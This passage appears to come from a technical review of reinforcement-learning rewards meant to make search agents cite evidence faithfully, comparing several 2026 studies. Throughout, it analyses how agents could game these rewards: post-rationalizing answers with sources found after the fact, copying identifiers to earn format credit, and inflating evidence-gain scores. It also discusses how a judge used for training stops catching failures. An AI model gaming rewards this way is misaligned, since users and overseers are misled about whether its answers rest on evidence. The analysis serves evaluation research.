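A reward based only on the outcome would be 1 for both runs. The gate matters because if support earned only a small bonus, an unsupported correct answer would still receive most of the reward. When Chen and colleagues removed the gate but kept the term $0.5\,r_{\text{faith}}$, fabrication rose from 4.7% to 12.8%. When they removed both the gate and the term, it reached 28.5%, even though the rewards for relevant and efficient searching remained.

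A hard gate also magnifies the effect of the classifier's mistakes. In the well-cited run, the agent infers that the patient's kidney function is good enough for the drug from a label that gives the minimum level. If the classifier scored that claim at 0.69, the run's total would drop from 1.61 to −0.09, slightly below the poorly cited run's total. The gate therefore discourages small, reasonable inferences and favours close paraphrase. The effect seems modest, since word overlap between claims and their sources rose only from 0.31 after the example runs to 0.34 after the gated training.

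### How post-rationalization could pass the gate

An agent could earn the full 1.61 without using the evidence to choose its answer. It could recall the right drugs, run the same three searches to find sources that agree, and write three claims that those sources support. Every citation would be correct, and the gate would reward the agent for finding suitable sources after it had chosen its answer. The high coverage score does suggest that this agent did not limit itself to one safe claim.

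Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their reward can enforce only support, not causal influence. They tested influence separately by replacing the search results with results for other questions or with a notice that nothing relevant was found. The table shows percent accuracy on the 800 questions.

| Training | Irrelevant results | No results |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 61.3 | 57.9 |
| Examples, then outcome-only reward | 69.4 | 67.8 |
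| Examples, then gated reward | 58.5 | 54.6 |

Outcome-only training raised the agent's accuracy by 9.9 points when it was given no results, about twice the gain on the benchmarks with real results. Much of what the agent learned must therefore have been how to answer without evidence. The gated agent is about as accurate as the outcome-only agent under normal conditions but scores 11 points lower when the results are irrelevant. This gap is better evidence that the gated agent relies on documents than any fabrication rate.

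The paper reports that irrelevant results lowered the gated agent's accuracy by 16.6 points and the outcome-only agent's by 5.2. The sizes of these drops are less certain, because the starting accuracies match the full-benchmark averages to two decimal places and so probably come from a different set of questions than the accuracies with irrelevant results. The gated agent was also instructed to say when evidence was insufficient, so some of its drop may come from refusals. Refusing would be sensible, but it would not show that the agent's normal answers came from the documents. Even with no results, the gated agent answered more than half of the questions correctly.

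### Why another study found no change

The rise in fabrication does not necessarily contradict *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, in which Khan and Bhuyan found that outcome-only training left citation behaviour about the same. Chen and colleagues measure whether claims have support, while Khan and Bhuyan measure whether citations move when someone plants an answer's words in another passage.

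An agent's fabrication rate can rise while its citations follow planted words as often as before. Suppose an agent used to make three claims with supporting citations, and after training it adds a remembered fact without a citation. Its fabrication rate rises from 0 to 25%, but the result for the three cited claims does not change. Khan and Bhuyan would not have recorded the extra claim, because they excluded any answer in which a sentence lacked a citation.

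Both papers tested Search-R1. On the medical questions, its fabrication rate was 25.2%, compared with 17.7% for the original Qwen model with ordinary retrieval. On the planted words, it did about as well as the original Qwen model. The medical comparison is less controlled because Search-R1 ran its own searches in a field it had not trained on. Chen and colleagues also started with a model that had already practised careful citation, so it had more good behaviour to lose during outcome-only training.

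### Rewarding a verdict on each search

Ma and colleagues designed a training reward that involves changing the evidence. Their agent, also based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, can search the web, open pages and consult a knowledge graph. Software gives every result an identifier. After each tool call, the agent must begin its reasoning by stating whether the results were helpful ("yes" or "no") and listing the identifiers of the helpful ones.

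The citation reward is +1 for a step in the right format and −1 otherwise. The format is right if the markers are valid, the identifiers exist, and a "yes" comes with at least one identifier and a "no" with none. An agent could earn this reward every time by writing "yes" and copying the first identifier on the list.

The perturbation reward tests whether the verdict depends on the text. If $q$ is the probability of "yes" with the real results and $q'$ the probability after an edit, then

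$$R_{\text{pt}} = s\,(q' - q).$$

If the agent's verdict was "yes", software replaces the cited results with text on an unrelated topic and sets $s$ to −1. A fall in the probability from 0.9 to 0.2 gives a score of 0.7. If the verdict was "no", the software replaces one result with an invented passage that seems relevant to the query and sets $s$ to +1. A rise from 0.1 to 0.6 gives a score of 0.5. To save computation, the main experiments test only one step per run.

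This removes the benefit of giving verdicts indiscriminately, but the reward doesn't depend on whether the edit changes the answer. An agent could learn to recognise whether text is on topic, give the appropriate verdict, and then answer from memory. It wouldn't have to notice what the text states, since an article about Germany that names Bonn as the capital is as much on topic as one that names Berlin. The invented passages don't have to be true either, so the reward may teach an agent to accept anything that looks relevant.

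Experiments in other settings suggest that training a model's stated judgements may not change what it does. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) trained an agent for games and robot tasks to state a belief before each action. The improvement from training came from rewarding the action. Also rewarding the belief left accuracy about the same on one benchmark (35.3% to 35.9%) and lowered it on two others, in one case from 55.5% to 45.8%.

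### Linking the answer to the evidence

Ma and colleagues also reward the answer itself. A judging model, GPT-4o-mini, scores how well the cited results support the answer ($R_{\text{support}}$), and another score measures whether the answer is correct ($R_{\text{correct}}$). The answer reward is a mixture:

$$R_a = \alpha R_{\text{support}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{correct}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa(\tau - \bar{c})}}.$$

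Here $\bar{c}$ is the agent's recent average correctness, while $\tau$ and $\kappa$ set when and how sharply the mixture changes. With $\tau = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 10$, for example, $\alpha$ is 0.88 when the agent is right 30% of the time and 0.12 when it is right 70% of the time. Therefore, the agent gets credit for supported answers early on, when correct ones are rare, and mostly for correct answers later.

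The overall reward is the average of the citation, perturbation and answer rewards, or −1 for a badly formatted run. An agent that recalls the right answer, cites a result that agrees with it, and judges relevance well might earn 1, 0.9 and 1, for an average of 0.97 out of 1. As accuracy improves, the mixture puts less weight on the only part of the reward that compares the answer with the evidence.

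Ma and colleagues tested the agent on seven question sets. A judging model rated its answers correct 67% of the time on average, against 60% for DeepResearcher with the same added tools. On F1, which doesn't depend on a judge, the advantage was 4.6 points, though other agents scored higher on three of the seven sets. Part of the advantage may come from the GPT-5 example runs that the new agent was first trained on. Training on those examples alone produced an agent that was correct only 42% of the time, so reinforcement learning evidently contributed much of the final accuracy.

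The ablations compare performance during training. Testing two steps per run instead of one made learning more stable and raised the final score. With a fixed mixture of support and correctness, the agent learned more slowly and ended with a lower score. Removing the support score made training unstable and often caused it to collapse. Ma and colleagues interpret the gain from extra perturbations as a sign that the agent's answers depend more on what it retrieves, but the ablations show only that the rewards help it learn to answer questions.

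In their most direct test, Ma and colleagues replaced a tool's results with the single word "content". DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information, while the new agent gave the verdict "no" and tried another tool. The researchers describe this as typical of full runs but give no rates. The test closely resembles the perturbation used in training, so success mainly shows that the agent learned the training task. Changing a fact on the page while keeping the page plausible would reveal more about whether the answer depends on the page.

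### Paying for evidence that makes the answer likelier

A reward can instead measure how much the evidence helps the model predict the right answer. Hu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-3D*, used this method for agents that answer questions about three-dimensional rooms. The agent requests evidence once from one of four tools, such as a list of objects with their directions or a cropped picture. For each attempt, software calculates

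$$\text{gain} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\big[\ln P(y_k \mid x, a, e) - \ln P(y_k \mid x, a, m)\big].$$

The $y_k$ are the $L$ tokens of the correct answer, $x$ is the question, $a$ is the agent's request, $e$ is the evidence, and $m$ is the placeholder that replaces $e$. If the correct answer is a single token whose probability is 0.8 with the evidence and 0.2 without it, the gain is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. As with other tests that remove evidence, the gain is close to 0 if the model already knows the answer.

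This removes much of the incentive to post-rationalize. Searching for sources that agree with a remembered answer adds little to the answer's probability, so the agent receives little reward. Naming its guess in the request may even lower the agent's gain, because the request remains when the evidence is removed, and the guess can then make the answer likely without the evidence. An agent could also exploit this by naming a wrong object in the request, which could make the correct answer less likely without the evidence and so inflate the gain.

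The calculation also leaves out the agent's written reasoning and answer, so it rewards an agent for requesting informative evidence even if the agent then ignores that evidence. Hu and colleagues exclude the reasoning because it may already contain the conclusion, which would make the answer recoverable even after the evidence was removed.

Another weakness is that the reward can amplify meaningless differences when the evidence hardly matters. The method subtracts the group's average from each gain, divides by the group's standard deviation, and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. In a group of two, gains of 1 and −1 become 0.73 and 0.27, but so do gains of 0.001 and −0.001.

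Training Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that handles images, with rewards only for answers and format gave a score of 62.6 out of 100 on the main benchmark. Adding the evidence reward raised the score to 63.2. A separate method that made the agent try neglected tools raised it to 64.7 on its own, and the two together raised it to 65.7. The score depended far more on what replaced the evidence. Using random tokens instead of the fixed placeholder lowered it from 65.7 to 62.2, and using results from a different tool lowered it to 21.2.

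Hu and colleagues then edited the evidence so that the correct answer changed. The fully trained agent's accuracy barely fell, from 56.8% to 55.9%, while the model trained only on examples fell from 49.7% to 43.4%. This is a good test because it checks the answer and uses a different edit from the one in training. But the test does not include the agent trained on answers and format alone, so ordinary reinforcement learning might account for the improvement.

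Even a direct reward for dependence can have a small effect. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model that decides when to intervene, adding a bonus for "behavioral dependence". Measured dependence fell from 0.126 before reinforcement learning to 0.046 after training for accuracy alone. With the bonus it was 0.080, which made up less than half of that drop.

### Whether faithfulness costs accuracy

Developers might hesitate to use such rewards if they make agents less accurate. In *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models to answer multi-step questions from a fixed set of documents. One reward came from a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which checked whether the documents supported their written reasoning and whether the answer followed from it.

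The table shows results for the seven-billion-parameter model when its output contained only reasoning and an answer. Each cell gives the percentage of exactly matching answers, then the percentage of outputs that the judge considered faithful.

| Training | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4 / 76.5 | 60.1 / 93.7 | 60.8 / 86.7 |
| Answer and format reward | 46.2 / 81.7 | 60.9 / 93.0 | 73.6 / 91.3 |
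| Judge's reward added | 48.0 / 83.2 | 62.6 / 95.0 | 75.6 / 92.9 |

Across four output formats and three datasets, the judge's reward raised exact matches by an average of 1.75 points and faithfulness by 1.89. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, did not benefit, and it answered almost nothing correctly after training with the most elaborate format.

Rewarding only answers and format did little harm here, in sharp contrast to the medical agent. Faithfulness fell by less than a point on one dataset and rose on the other two. One likely reason is that these questions are hard to answer from memory. Jin and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B can answer very few MuSiQue questions without documents, whereas the medical agent, before reinforcement learning, answered 58% of its questions with no retrieved results. An outcome-only reward may damage citations most when an agent can answer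 correctly without reading. However, the two papers measure support differently, and nobody has tested this explanation by varying only the questions.

The medical results also show little loss of accuracy under normal conditions. The gated agent scored 75.1% and the outcome-only agent 74.6%, a difference too small to count as an improvement given the variation between training runs. When Chen and colleagues doubled the weight on support, accuracy fell to 74.1% and the agent began to hedge.

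The gated agent's accuracy deficit is larger when retrieval fails, at 11 points with irrelevant results. A user who only wants the most accurate guess would prefer the agent that falls back on memory, but one who relies on the citations might accept the lower accuracy, especially if the gated agent warns them when it lacks evidence. This tradeoff doesn't show up in accuracy scores on benchmarks where search works well.

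### Why an audit needs a different measure

An imperfect measure of evidence use becomes less reliable once an agent has been trained with it as a reward. Suppose an untrained agent makes 100 runs, of which 60 have proper support and 40 do not. A judge accepts all 60 supported runs and rejects 77% of the unsupported ones, so it accepts about 69 in total. If training eliminates the kinds of run that the judge rejects and keeps the others in proportion, the judge will accept every run afterwards, but only 87% (60/69) will have proper support. That is an improvement on 60%, but the judge now misses every remaining failure, although a test before training would have shown that it catches most of them.

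The 77% is realistic. Human annotators checked 500 outputs from the model that Liu and colleagues trained and agreed with the judge 93% of the time on average. But agreement was easy because most outputs were good. In 108 outputs, the annotators found reasoning that the cited documents did not support. The judge had accepted 25 of these, so it caught 77%. Liu and colleagues used the same judge for training and for their main evaluation, so their gain in faithfulness is open to the same doubt as the gain from VERITAS. That doubt does not apply to their gain in exact matches.

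It helps to evaluate an agent with a different judge from the one used to train it. Chen and colleagues trained with a small classifier, evaluated with GPT-5.5, and compared GPT-5.5's verdicts with those of Gemini 3.1 Pro and physicians. An agent that had only learned the classifier's quirks would probably not have satisfied all of them. But these checks only test whether a source supports a claim, so an agent skilled at answering from memory and then finding supporting sources would pass them all.

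The audit therefore has to measure something that training did not reward. If training used entailment, an auditor can replace or reverse the evidence and see whether the answer changes, as Chen and colleagues did in part. If training used masked or off-topic evidence, the auditor can change a single fact on an otherwise ordinary page. The developer also has to keep the audit out of training decisions. Picking the best of ten trained versions by audit score would favor versions that benefit from any flaws in the audit, and the developer would need fresh edits to measure how well the chosen version uses its evidence.
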